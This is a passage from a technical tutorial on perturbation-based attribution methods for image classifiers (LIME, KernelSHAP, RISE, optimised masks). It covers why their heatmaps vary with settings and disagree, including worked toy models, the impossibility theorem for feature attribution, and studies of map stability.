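LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) hides several regions at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it for any kind of classifier, of text as well as images. For a photograph, the software first divides the picture into superpixels. It then makes many altered copies, each with a random selection of superpixels greyed out, and records the classifier's probability for each copy. Finally it fits a simple formula that predicts these probabilities from the visible superpixels:

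g(z) = w_0 + w_1 z_1 + w_2 z_2 + … + w_n z_n

Here z_i is 1 if superpixel i is visible and 0 if it is grey, and the weight w_i becomes the attribution of that superpixel. The software chooses the weights that minimise

sum over all copies of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², with π(z) = exp(−D² / σ²)

D is the distance between the altered copy and the original photograph, and copies that resemble the original count for more. The user sets σ, which controls how quickly a copy's influence fades with distance. To keep the explanation short, the software retains only K superpixels and refits their weights.

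Suppose that hiding either the tower or the lamp halves a copy's influence on the fit, and that hiding both cuts it to a quarter. Fitting the formula to all four versions of the lighthouse photograph then gives the tower a weight of 0.53 and the lamp 0.33. Both are a little lower than the occlusion values because the fit also reflects what each region adds when the other is hidden.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a photograph of a Labrador with an acoustic guitar. The network gave "electric guitar" a probability of 0.32, "acoustic guitar" 0.24 and "Labrador" 0.21. With K set to 10, the superpixels for "electric guitar" included the fretboard, which both kinds of guitar have, so the network's mistake looked understandable.

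They also tested LIME on classifiers of product reviews that used at most 10 known words or other features per review. LIME recovered more than 90% of these features on average. A procedure that removed one feature at a time did much worse on decision trees, because removing a single feature often did not change the prediction. This is good evidence for hiding several features at once, though the test used text rather than images.

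Ribeiro and colleagues name two limits. A model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro" relies on a property of the whole picture, which no selection of superpixels can express. The classifier may also behave too differently from a weighted sum, even on copies close to the photograph. They suggest measuring how well the formula fits and showing the result to the user. Users can't tell from the map alone whether the fit is good.

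### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

LIME's attributions depend on σ, and the method doesn't specify the right value. In 2017 Lundberg and Lee proposed replacing LIME's weights with ones that produce Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its members. Here the superpixels are the team members and the classifier's output is the winnings.

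The Shapley value of a superpixel is the amount it adds to the output when it appears, averaged over every order in which the superpixels could appear. If the tower appears first, it raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.5, and the lamp then adds another 0.4. If the lamp appears first, it adds 0.2 and the tower then adds 0.6. The averages are 0.5 for the tower and 0.3 for the lamp. For n superpixels the formula is

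φ_i = sum over all sets S without i of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S and i) − f(S)]

S is a set of visible superpixels, and |S| is the number of superpixels in it. The fraction is the share of all orders in which the superpixels in S, and no others, appear before i.

Shapley values always add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the full photograph and the fully hidden one, here 0.8. Integrated Gradients has the same property, called completeness. Regions that never change the output get zero, and interchangeable regions get equal values. The tutorial *Computing and evaluating saliency maps for image classification* (Gomez and Mouchère, 2023) adds a property called consistency, which means that if the model changes so that a superpixel contributes more, its value does not fall. Lundberg and Lee showed that only Shapley values have this set of properties. The proof does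 not specify how to divide up the picture or what to put in place of a hidden region, so two users can both compute correct Shapley values and get different maps.

An exact calculation needs the output for every possible selection of superpixels. With 50 superpixels there are 2^50 selections, about 1.1 quadrillion, which would take more than 35,000 years at a thousand runs per second. KernelSHAP estimates the values from a sample. It fits the same kind of formula as LIME but gives each selection the influence

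π(S) = (n − 1) / [C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|)]

where C(n, |S|) is the number of selections of that size. The formula divides by zero for the full photograph and the fully hidden one, so the software forces the fit to match both exactly. With 50 superpixels, a copy that hides only one of them has an influence of 0.02, and so does a copy that shows only one. A copy that shows 25 has an influence of about 6 × 10^−16, although there are 126 trillion such copies to share the work. LIME relies mostly on nearly complete photographs, whereas KernelSHAP relies just as much on nearly empty ones.

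### RISE

RISE (randomized input sampling for explanation), which Petsiuk and colleagues published in 2018, also hides many regions at random but skips the fitting. The software switches the cells of a coarse grid on or off at random, enlarges the grid smoothly to the size of the photograph and multiplies the two. After N such masks, the value of pixel i is

R_i = [1 / (N × p)] × sum over masks k of f(x × M_k) × M_k(i)

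M_k(i) is the visibility of pixel i under mask k, from 0 to 1, and p is its average visibility. If masks only switch pixels fully on or off, R_i is the average output over the masks that leave pixel i visible.

If each region of the lighthouse photograph is visible half the time, the tower gets 0.7, the average of 0.9 and 0.5, and the lamp gets 0.6. A patch of sky that has no effect gets 0.45, the average over all four cases. A RISE value above zero therefore does not show that a pixel matters, and only differences within the map are informative.

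The averages need many masks to become stable. Suppose the outputs typically vary by 0.3 from one mask to the next. With 100 masks, each pixel is visible in about 50 of them, and chance shifts its average by around 0.04. With 8,000 masks, this shift drops below 0.005. Gomez and Mouchère report that Petsiuk and colleagues used 8,000 masks per image for a ResNet-50, with a 7 × 7 grid.

### Optimised masks

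Fong and Vedaldi's method, also from 2017, searches for a good mask instead of averaging over random ones. Abhishek and Kamath describe its aim as a small, smooth mask that makes the class score drop considerably. The mask gives each pixel a number m between 0 (unchanged) and 1 (fully blurred). Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, a study of how the settings of attribution methods affect their maps, write the quantity to minimise in a form equivalent to

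λ_1 × (sum of all m) + λ_2 × (roughness of the mask) + f(blurred image)

The roughness is the total difference between neighbouring mask values. Without this term, the search could produce a scattered pattern of tiny changes that fools the network without hiding anything recognisable. For the same reason, the software uses a small mask that it enlarges and averages the last term over slightly shifted copies of the image.

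The software improves the mask step by step, using the derivative of the whole expression with respect to each mask value. The method therefore needs gradients even though it alters the image, so it is unsuitable when only the classifier's output is available.

λ_1 controls how much of the image the mask covers. Suppose the tower fills 10% of the lighthouse photograph and the lamp 2%, and ignore roughness. At a penalty of 0.01 for each percent covered, hiding both regions adds a penalty of 0.12 and leaves a probability of 0.1, for a total of 0.22, the lowest possible. At a penalty of 0.05, hiding both gives a total of 0.7, while hiding only the lamp gives 0.6. The tower therefore disappears from the map, although the classifier and the photograph are the same and the tower has the larger effect. In later work, Fong and colleagues let the user fix the area, and the software searches for the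 mask of that size that has the greatest effect. An area is easier to understand than a penalty, but the user still has to choose it.

### How many runs each method needs

The number of runs occlusion needs depends on the patch size and the step between positions. A patch of 29 × 29 pixels that moves 3 pixels at a time has (224 − 29)/3 + 1 = 66 positions along each side of a 224 × 224 image, or 4,356 in total. The table compares this with typical settings for the other methods.

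| Method | Setting | Runs for one map |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | none | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Occlusion | 29-pixel patch, step of 3 | 4,356 forward |
| LIME | 500 or 1,000 altered copies | 500 or 1,000 forward |
| Exact Shapley values | 50 superpixels | about 1.1 quadrillion forward |
| KernelSHAP | sample size set by the user | one forward per sampled selection |
| RISE | 7 × 7 grid, ResNet-50 | 8,000 forward |
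| Optimised masks | 300 steps | at least 300 forward and 300 backward |

Gomez and Mouchère say LIME needs 15,000 runs per image, but Ribeiro and colleagues used that number for text reviews. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues reported that LIME took about 10 minutes per image for an Inception network.

A backward pass takes roughly twice as long as a forward pass, so computing a plain gradient takes about as long as three forward passes. The gradient covers all 50,176 pixels of the image, whereas occlusion tests only three positions in the same time. Modern hardware processes many altered copies in parallel, so a few thousand runs are practical for a single photograph. They become slow for thousands of photographs, and expensive when the provider of a large model charges by the run.

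### The size of the hidden region and what fills it

Every method in this group needs a decision about the size of the hidden regions and about what to put there instead.

Bansal and colleagues illustrated the effect of patch size with a tennis ball on a black background. When the ball was 84 pixels wide, patches of 5, 17 and 29 pixels produced blank maps because enough of the ball remained visible at every position. When the ball was 19 pixels wide, the highlighted square grew with the patch and became larger than the ball. A 53-pixel patch touches this ball whenever their centres are less than 36 pixels apart, so the marked area can be up to about 71 pixels wide. In a photograph of a white fence that filled much of the frame, even the 53-pixel patch barely changed the probability. The right patch size depends on the size of the important feature, which is part of what the map is meant to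 show.

The filling causes problems similar to those of the baseline in Integrated Gradients. A grey patch over a grey road changes almost nothing, so the road looks unimportant. A grey patch might also resemble a television screen, and if this raises the probability of "television", the probability of "lighthouse" falls even when the patch covers only sky.

Ordinary photographs rarely have a grey square in the middle or half their superpixels missing, so a network trained on them may give fairly arbitrary output for such images. Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, report that Bluecher and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that a drop in probability may come from the strangeness of the altered image rather than the loss of evidence. Bluecher and colleagues proposed using the network's remaining confidence in the original class to measure how natural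 the altered image is. This measure is useful but ambiguous, since confidence also stays high when the filling leaves some of the evidence in place.

More natural fillings make the altered image look less strange. Fong and Vedaldi's blur resembles an out-of-focus photograph. Zintgraf and colleagues filled each patch with random values drawn to suit its surroundings and averaged the results. This was very slow. Abhishek and Kamath cite an average of 70 minutes per explanation for a VGG-16 network, even on a graphics processor. But if a very realistic filling replaces a dog's covered ear with a plausible new one, the probability of "dog" hardly falls, and the ear looks irrelevant.

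In a 2025 comparison cited by Schlegel and Hänsch, Pihlgren and Främling varied the steps of a RISE-like procedure separately. They found that how they divided the picture and sampled the masks could affect the explanations more than how they turned the outputs into attributions.

### How far the maps change with the settings

Bansal and colleagues applied four methods to a photograph that a ResNet-50 had labelled "match stick" with a probability of 0.535. For each method they tried three values of one setting and left everything else alone. All 12 maps were different:

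- LIME's map changed with the random seed, the number that determines which superpixels the software happens to hide.
- In the occlusion maps, the area of positive evidence around the flame grew as the patch went from 5 to 29 to 53 pixels.
- The optimised mask became more scattered as the blur radius rose from 5 to 30.
- SmoothGrad's map became smoother as the number of noisy copies rose from 50 to 800.

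They then repeated such comparisons for 1,735 photographs that four networks all classified correctly. Two of the networks were ordinary versions of GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. The other two had the same designs but were trained on images with small, deliberately misleading changes to the pixels, which makes a network robust to such changes. The table gives the average structural similarity index between maps of the same photograph under different settings. Identical maps score 1.

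| Setting varied | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 | Robust GoogLeNet | Robust ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad: copies, 50 to 800 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Occlusion: patch size, 5 to 53 pixels | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Occlusion: patch size, 52 to 54 pixels | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| LIME: random seed | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Optimised mask: random seed | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

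The LIME result is the most worrying because the random seed has no meaning. Ribeiro and colleagues had described LIME as fairly robust to sampling noise, but this seems too optimistic for images at the sample sizes people use. Using more altered copies or averaging over several seeds would bring the maps closer together. More computation would not remove the differences caused by patch size, because maps for small and large patches measure the effects of different changes.

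LIME maps can also look more stable than they are. The superpixel outlines stay the same from run to run, even though the attributions inside them change. Bansal and colleagues suggest the fixed outlines are why the maps scored high on a measure that compares the edges in two images.

SmoothGrad's scores are surprising because Smilkov and colleagues observed that using more than about 50 copies made little visible difference. Both findings can be true, since the maps look much the same to a viewer while the values of individual pixels continue to shift as copies are added. Those shifts matter to anyone who uses the values in a calculation. Changing the amount of noise also altered the maps considerably.

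A tiny change in a setting can affect a map's apparent quality. The ResNet-50 maps made with patches of 52, 53 and 54 pixels were nearly identical, but their error in locating the main object varied. The error averaged 0.46, and its typical standard deviation across the three patch sizes for a single photograph was 0.12, about a quarter of the average.

Averages over many photographs hide most of this variation. A new seed can change the one map a user sees, but it makes some LIME maps better and others worse, so the average score hardly changes. Bansal and colleagues found that changing the number of superpixels moved the average of one such score 130.5 times as much as changing the seed did.

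### Robust networks

SmoothGrad and optimised masks produced much more stable maps for the robust networks. These networks' plain gradients also showed recognisable outlines, such as the shape of a goblet, instead of scattered dots. When Bansal and colleagues added noise to the photographs, the pixel rankings in these gradient maps stayed about 36 times as similar as those for the ordinary networks.

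Optimised masks settled after about 10 steps for the robust networks. For the ordinary ResNet-50, the mask for one photograph of a couch was stable at step 209, noisy at steps 289, 309 and 319 (close to the usual stopping point of 300), stable again by 379 and noisy at 449. Bansal and colleagues picked this photograph because the two networks differed so much on it, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

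The advantage does not extend to all methods. Over the wide range of patch sizes, the robust ResNet-50 had less stable occlusion maps than the ordinary one, at 0.69 against 0.82. For LIME, the robust networks did better on some measures of similarity but not consistently on all three. Bansal and colleagues suggest that training on small changes to pixels does not prepare a network for the loss of whole patches. The robust networks were also less accurate than the ordinary ones, at 56.25% against 75.59% for the ResNet-50 and 50.94% against 68.86% for the GoogLeNet.

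Cleaning up maps can also hide differences between networks. The plain gradients of the ordinary and the robust ResNet-50 had an average similarity of only 0.239. Using guided backpropagation for the ordinary network raised it to 0.377, and SmoothGrad made the maps more alike as the number of copies grew. A person comparing the cleaner maps could conclude that the two networks work in much the same way, even though their plain gradients are quite different.

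### A test on radar images of floods

In July 2026, Schlegel and Hänsch, of the German Aerospace Center, published a benchmark that tested the choice of filling in detail on satellite radar images of floods. They used about 450 images with water areas marked by hand. Their network, a U-Net, labels every pixel as water or background instead of giving the whole image one label. The attribution of a patch is therefore the average drop in the probability of water across the area the network had marked as water, excluding the patch itself.

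One comparison used patches of 8, 32 and 128 pixels, as squares or as superpixels of similar size, in 512 × 512 pixel images. Large patches produced larger attributions but coarse maps, in which a narrow river and the land beside it shared one value. Small patches and superpixels followed the shape of the water better. If square patches don't overlap, reducing their width from 128 to 8 pixels raises the number of classifier runs from 16 to 4,096.

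They tried five fillings: the lowest value in the image data, the average background value, a random value typical of the surroundings, a patch from another image, and the patch's own pixels in shuffled order. To check the maps, they replaced regions in order of attribution, highest first, and measured how well the network still found the water. They used the Dice score, which is 1 for a perfect match with the hand-marked water. If a map is faithful, the score should fall early. They used 44 test images after excluding those with too much cloud.

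Filling patches with the lowest value gave similar maps for every kind of scene, with the background as the main evidence. But water looks dark in radar images, so a patch of the lowest value resembles water. Placing it on land confuses the network, and the land then appears important. These maps were among the most consistent in the study but also among the least faithful. When Schlegel and Hänsch replaced the supposedly most important regions, the Dice score stayed close to 0.8 for a long time, and in some groups of images it dropped only after they had replaced 85% to 95% of the regions.

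Replacing parts of the image with the average background value, a random local value or a patch from another image gave broadly similar maps, probably because most of the data set is background. In these maps, water counted in favour of the prediction in some scenes and against it in others. Where water ranked highest, the Dice score fell to about 0.3 after the first 10% or 30% of replacements, depending on the group. Where the background ranked highest, the score fell late, which showed that the maps had missed what the network relied on.

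Shuffling kept the pixel values but destroyed their arrangement, and the resulting maps mainly marked shorelines. These maps did well in the test on scenes with narrow rivers and small pools. Schlegel and Hänsch warn that this may be a coincidence, because small pools consist largely of shoreline. The maps may mark the pools because shuffling breaks up their edges, and so score well for finding water.

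The test depended on what replaced the altered regions. When the researchers first tried random noise, the network labelled the noisy regions as water whatever had been there before. They then switched to replacing water with the average background value and background with the average water value. This makes sense with only two classes, but it may favour maps that were themselves computed using the background average. They also sorted the images into groups partly by the attributions in those same maps, so the sorting itself produced some of the contrast between groups. A network that outlines water in radar images may also react differently from one that classifies photographs.

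Schlegel and Hänsch advise users to choose a filling that suits the task and the data, check how it affects the model's output, and treat it as part of the explanation. In radar images, for example, a pixel value has a physical meaning, so a standard grey or black patch can look like a lake.

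## Why the methods give different answers

Two methods can disagree about a prediction without either containing a mistake. A toy model with only two inputs is small enough to show this by hand. Its output is

f = x_1 × x_2²

and the input to explain is (1, 1), where the output is 1. The two inputs could be the brightness of two patches in a picture. The baseline is (0, 0), two black patches, where the output is 0.

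The derivatives are x_2² and 2 × x_1 × x_2, so the gradient is 1 for the first input and 2 for the second. Occlusion removes one input at a time and gives 1 and 1, because the output falls to 0 whichever patch is blacked out. Integrated Gradients follows both inputs as they rise together from 0 to 1. At a fraction α of the way, the derivatives are α² and 2α², which average 1/3 and 2/3 over the path.

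For Shapley values, the input that appears first adds nothing and the input that appears second adds 1. Each input comes second in half of the orders, so both get 1/2. A LIME fit that gives equal influence to all four combinations of visible and black patches also produces weights of 1/2, with a constant of −1/4. (Without the constant, the weights would be 1/3.)

| Method | x_1 and x_2 | Question that the numbers answer |
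|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 and 2 | How fast does the output change if this input changes very slightly? |
| Removing one input | 1 and 1 | How much does the output fall if only this input goes to its baseline? |
| Integrated Gradients | 1/3 and 2/3 | If all inputs move from baseline to image together, how much of the rise comes from this one? |
| Shapley values | 1/2 and 1/2 | How much does this input add on average, over every order in which the inputs could appear? |
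| LIME, equal influence | 1/2 and 1/2 | What weight does this input get in the weighted sum that best fits all the on-off combinations? |

All of these numbers are correct. Which patch matters more depends on whether a patch is changed slightly or removed. The second patch matters more according to the gradient, which measures the effect of a slight change, while the two matter equally according to the Shapley values, which measure the effect of removal.

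The baseline can change the result as much as the method can. If the baseline is (0, 1), the second patch is already bright at the start of the path, so Integrated Gradients gives 1 and 0, as do Shapley values and single removal. The gradient stays at 1 and 2 because it uses no baseline. Sarpong and Commey give a similar example with the simpler model x_1 × x_2, where changing one coordinate of the baseline changes the Integrated Gradients values from 1/2 and 1/2 to 0 and 1.

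### Two ears, either of which is enough

Now let the output be min(1, x_1 + x_2), which rises with the sum of the inputs until it reaches 1. At (1, 1) the sum is 2, so slightly changing or removing either input has no effect, and the gradient and single removal both give each input 0. On the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the output rises during the first half and stays flat during the second, so Integrated Gradients gives each input 1/2. Shapley values are also 1/2 each, because in each of the two possible orders the input added first contributes 1 and the other contributes 0.

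Suppose either of a dog's ears is enough for a classifier to output "dog". Hiding one ear then leaves the output unchanged, so an occlusion map with ear-sized patches shows both ears as dark. A Shapley map gives each ear half of the output, which might well lead a reader to expect, wrongly, that hiding one ear would halve the output.

The first toy model needs both inputs and the second needs only one, yet each input gets a Shapley value of 1/2 in both models. A Shapley map therefore can't show whether a classifier needs both ears or just one. Removing one input at a time does separate the two models, giving each input a value of 1 in the first and 0 in the second. But a patch of sky that the classifier ignores also gets 0. To tell a redundant ear from an irrelevant one, a user needs both maps, or one more run of the classifier with both ears covered.

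### Approximations over different neighbourhoods

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, put eight methods into one mathematical form. Each method replaces the classifier f with a weighted sum g of the inputs and chooses the weights that minimise

average of loss(f, g) over altered copies of the image

The weights are the attributions. The methods differ in the set of copies they use, which Han and colleagues call the neighbourhood, and in whether the loss compares the outputs of f and g or their derivatives.

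| Method | Altered copies | Loss compares |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | Gaussian noise added | derivatives |
| Plain gradient | Gaussian noise added, shrinking to zero | derivatives |
| Integrated Gradients | all inputs multiplied by one random factor from 0 to 1 | derivatives |
| Gradient times input | the same, with the factor approaching 1 | derivatives |
| C-LIME | Gaussian noise added | outputs |
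| LIME | random features set to zero, copies close to the original count most | outputs |
| KernelSHAP | random features set to zero, with the Shapley weighting | outputs |
| Occlusion | one feature set to zero | drop in output |

SmoothGrad averages the derivatives at many noisy copies of the image. The mean of a set of numbers has the smallest average squared distance to them, so SmoothGrad's weights are the ones that best match those derivatives. Integrated Gradients uses dimmed copies of the image instead, and the chain rule multiplies each derivative by the value of its pixel.

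C-LIME is a version of LIME that adds noise instead of hiding features. With enough noisy copies, it gives the same map as SmoothGrad without computing derivatives. The choice between gradients and perturbations therefore matters less than one might expect, but the choice of neighbourhood can change the attributions a great deal. In the first toy model, SmoothGrad gives 1 + σ² for x_1 and 2 for x_2, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The second input has about twice the attribution of the first when σ = 0.1, but the two are equal when σ = 1.

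Han and colleagues also prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any weighted sum could achieve over all possible inputs. However well an explanation fits the classifier in one neighbourhood, its largest error in some other neighbourhood is at least d. One such neighbourhood consists of the inputs on the straight line from the original image to the input for which the explanation is most wrong.

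The first toy model shows the trade-off. If the second patch dims from 1 to 0.9, the true output is 0.81. The gradient predicts 0.80, while the Shapley values, used as slopes, predict 0.95. If both patches go black, the true output is 0, which the Shapley values predict exactly, while the gradient predicts −2.

The input where an explanation fails may be one that nobody would ever give the classifier, and if the classifier is itself a weighted sum, d is zero and the theorem rules nothing out. Still, the theorem is useful in practice because it shows that searching for the best map is pointless until someone has specified which changes to the image the map should predict.

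Han and colleagues tested the methods on a network that predicts a country's life expectancy from 20 features. They altered the features that each method ranked lowest, which should barely change the prediction if the ranking is good. LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did best when they set the features to zero, but SmoothGrad and plain gradients did best when they added noise. The data were tables of numbers, but the same thing could easily happen with images, and two papers could then report opposite results about which methods are best because they altered the images differently.

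For continuous data such as pixels, Han and colleagues recommend methods that recover the model's weights when the model is a weighted sum. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and C-LIME do this. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input fail because they return each weight multiplied by its input. The test therefore selects methods that measure each pixel's influence on the output rather than its share of it. For the two-pixel model 3a + 0.5b with a = 0.1 and b = 1, returning the shares 0.3 and 0.5 would count as a failure, even for a reader who wanted to know the shares.

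Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation, deconvolution, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation don't fit the framework. This is a large gap, because many of the heatmaps people see come from Grad-CAM.

### The impossibility theorem

People often use a map to guess what would happen if the picture were a little different. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that a whole class of methods cannot support such guesses without further assumptions about the model. The theorem covers every method that has two properties:

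- **Complete:** the attributions add up to the model's output for the image minus its output for the baseline (or its average output, if there are several baselines).
- **Linear:** if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model.

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values are both complete and linear.

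An example with a single pixel shows why the theorem holds. Suppose the pixel's brightness is 0.8, the baseline is 0, and a user wants to know whether brightening the pixel slightly would raise the output. Three models give the following outputs, with straight lines between the points.

| | Output at 0 | at 0.7 | at 0.8 | at 0.9 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
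| Model B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Model C | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.4 |

With only one feature, completeness means the attribution must equal the output at 0.8 minus the output at 0. Models A and B therefore get the same attribution, although brightening the pixel raises the output of A and lowers that of B. Models A and C behave identically between 0.7 and 0.9 but get attributions with opposite signs. The attribution depends on the model's output at the baseline, which its behaviour near the pixel's actual value doesn't determine. Linearity extends the argument to images with many pixels. If a model's output depends on just one pixel, that pixel must get the attribution it would have on its own.

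Now suppose the user has some rule for turning an attribution into a verdict, possibly with a random element. If the rule returns "rising" for model A 70% of the time, it also does so for model B 70% of the time, because the attributions are the same. It is then right about B only 30% of the time. In general the theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where specificity and sensitivity are the rule's worst-case chances of being right about models with the one behaviour and models with the other. A coin toss achieves the same.

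The theorem applies only if the feature can vary continuously around its actual value and the baseline puts some weight outside the range of changes that the user cares about. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside that range with straight-line pieces outside it. A ReLU network of reasonable size can do this. The theorem does not cover methods that are not both complete and linear, such as plain gradients or Grad-CAM.

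The theorem doesn't compare methods with one another, although Sarpong and Commey summarise it as showing that disagreement is mathematically unavoidable because no method can have a small set of reasonable properties at once. In the theorem's counterexamples, all complete and linear methods give the feature exactly the same attribution, and the user still learns nothing about small changes. Agreement between an Integrated Gradients map and a Shapley map is therefore weak reassurance. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows formally that methods satisfying the usual axioms tend to produce similar attributions, so the axioms may explain the agreement.

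The theorem covers the worst case, so real networks may not resemble models A and B. Bilodeau and colleagues also found that, for a simple family of random curves and a baseline that meets a mild condition, the attribution and the slope differed in sign in 25% to 50% of cases. In a separate experiment, they trained convolutional networks on three sets of small images (handwritten digits, clothing and everyday objects) and changed single pixels by up to 10% of their range. They then tried to predict from the attributions whether brightening a pixel would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that pixel.

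On images, Shapley values, Integrated Gradients, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME all came close to random guessing. On tables of numbers, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better. The image result is weaker evidence against heatmaps than it seems, because the experiment sampled 10 single pixels per image, while people look at regions. However, the theorem also covers groups of features, so in principle it applies to regions too.

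Some questions still have reliable answers. For small enough changes, the gradient separates features that affect the output from those that don't, without error. If the model is a weighted sum, most methods describe it correctly. And anyone who can run the model can test a change directly. Suppose the output can change by at most L for each unit of change in a feature, and the user wants to know whether a change of up to δ can shift the output by ε or more. Running the model on n random values in that range detects such a shift with a probability of at least

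1 − (1 − 2ε / (L × δ))^n

and never raises a false alarm. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs give a probability of 92%. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For 10 pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues put it at roughly 20,000 runs.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) also concludes that readers learn nothing tangible about a model from a single explanation of one prediction, unless the developer also vouches that the model is simple or that the explanation stays stable for nearby inputs. Heatmaps rarely come with either assurance.

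### Shifting all the scores at once

Two maps from the same method can also differ because one explains the class score and the other explains the probability. If a network adds the same amount h to every class score, every term in the softmax formula grows by the same factor, exp(h), which cancels:

exp(S_c + h) / (sum of exp(S_k + h)) = exp(S_c) / (sum of exp(S_k))

The amount h can depend on the image. A network could add ten times the brightness of the top left pixel to every class score, and its probabilities would stay the same for every image. But the derivative of each score with respect to that pixel would rise by 10. A gradient map would then show a bright spot in the corner that is unrelated to how the network classifies images.

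The usual training loss depends only on the class probabilities, which stay the same if an equal amount is added to every class score, even if that amount varies from image to image. Training therefore doesn't fully determine the scores or their gradients. In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) question the common assumption that gradients of the scores show how a classifier tells classes apart. They interpret the scores as an implicit model of what images of each class look like. Bringing this model closer to the real distribution of images gave the gradient maps more structure and explanatory power, while moving it further away made the maps worse. A clean outline of a dog in a gradient map may therefore partly reflect what the network has learned about how dogs look, rather than what makes it choose "dog" over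 "cat".

The shift cancels if a map explains a probability or the difference between two scores, such as "dog" minus "cat". Simonyan and colleagues avoided probabilities because these also depend on the scores of other classes, but that dependence is not a drawback for someone who wants to know why the network chose "dog" over "cat". The algebra doesn't show how large such shifts are in trained networks, so it gives a reason to check which output a map explains but doesn't prove that score-based maps are wrong.

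Han and colleagues cite Srinivas and Fleuret as a reason for leaving Grad-CAM out of their framework. This seems inconsistent, because they include plain gradients, and the same shift would also alter a plain gradient map of a class score.

### When disagreement points to a fault

Sarpong and Commey argue that much of the reported disagreement is not a problem, because methods that compute different quantities should give different numbers. It would be strange, for example, if a plain gradient agreed with KernelSHAP. In their view, a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a baseline, a path, a set of perturbations and a definition of an absent feature, and otherwise reflects differences in those choices.

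They propose checking a disagreement in steps:

1. Make sure that both maps explain the same output, for example the score for "dog", and use the same features, such as pixels or superpixels.
2. Compare the baselines and what each method puts in place of a missing feature.
3. Recompute each map with more samples or steps to see how much of the difference is approximation error.
4. Only if all of this matches, report that the methods really disagree.

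Their example of a real problem is Integrated Gradients ranking features differently between runs with identical settings. Another would be the LIME maps that changed with the random seed in tests by Bansal and colleagues.

This advice is sound for finding errors in a calculation, but its condition is stricter than it looks. In the first toy model, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values share the output, features and baseline, but they still differ because they take different paths. Integrated Gradients brightens both inputs together, while Shapley values average two routes, one that brightens x_1 first (attributing 0 to x_1 and 1 to x_2) and one that brightens x_2 first (attributing 1 to x_1 and 0 to x_2). If the paths also matched, the two methods would compute the same quantity, and only an approximation error or a bug could make their results differ. Applied strictly, the principle therefore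 leaves hardly any disagreement from which we could learn about the model.

Differences between methods can reveal how a model works. If the effects of the inputs add up, single removal, Integrated Gradients, Shapley values and the equal-influence LIME fit all give identical numbers for the same baseline. If the methods' exact values differ, as they do for x_1 × x_2², the effect of one input must depend on another. In the example with the dog's ears, single removal gives each ear zero and Shapley values give each ear a half. Together, these results show that one ear can stand in for the other, which neither map shows alone.

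### A user with two pictures

A user who sees two different heatmaps of the same dog can rarely check whether they were made the same way, because a heatmap doesn't normally show which output it explains, which baseline the software used or how many samples it took. Even a user who has all these details learns only that the two heatmaps measure different things, and still has to work out which one is relevant.

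Which network has the more stable heatmaps can depend on the saliency method, as Elangovan and Ting (2026) found in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*. They trained three networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes and measured how much each network's heatmaps changed during the last phase of training. They used 2,430 X-rays that all three networks had classified correctly both before and after this phase. One method they used was LayerCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM that uses the gradient at each position instead of one average per feature map. With LayerCAM, InceptionV3 had the most stable maps. The areas marked before and after the phase had an average overlap of 0.777, compared with 0.699 for DenseNet201. With Grad-CAM++, DenseNet201's maps were more stable than InceptionV3's, with average overlaps of 0.690 and 0.643.

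This disagreement isn't a fault under Sarpong and Commey's principle, because the two methods weight the feature maps differently. Elangovan and Ting don't claim that the methods should agree either, but they ask what a doctor should make of two approved devices that give the same diagnosis and highlight different evidence. They propose that manufacturers name the attribution method in submissions to regulators and that researchers test claims about stability with several methods. Naming the method would do little for a doctor who doesn't know how LayerCAM works, though it would help a regulator who does.

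A user with access to the classifier can test the disagreement more directly by changing the picture. If one map marks the dog's left ear and the other leaves it dark, the user can cover the left ear, then the right, then both, and compare the outputs with the output for the original picture. These four runs would show whether the classifier needs both ears, either one or neither, for that picture and whatever was used to cover the ears. They would also show which map, if any, gave the right impression.

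## How far the maps differ in practice

Data scientists who use explanation methods at work often get conflicting explanations. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 of them at three American technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The researchers recruited through the companies' explainable-AI groups and mailing lists, so the participants probably compare methods more than most of their colleagues do.

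All but one of the 25 people thought it pointless to compare attribution values directly, because a LIME weight and a Shapley value are different quantities. Instead, they compared which features ranked highest (21 people), the signs of those features' attributions (19), the order of those features (18), and whether one feature of interest outranked another (16).

### Six measures of agreement

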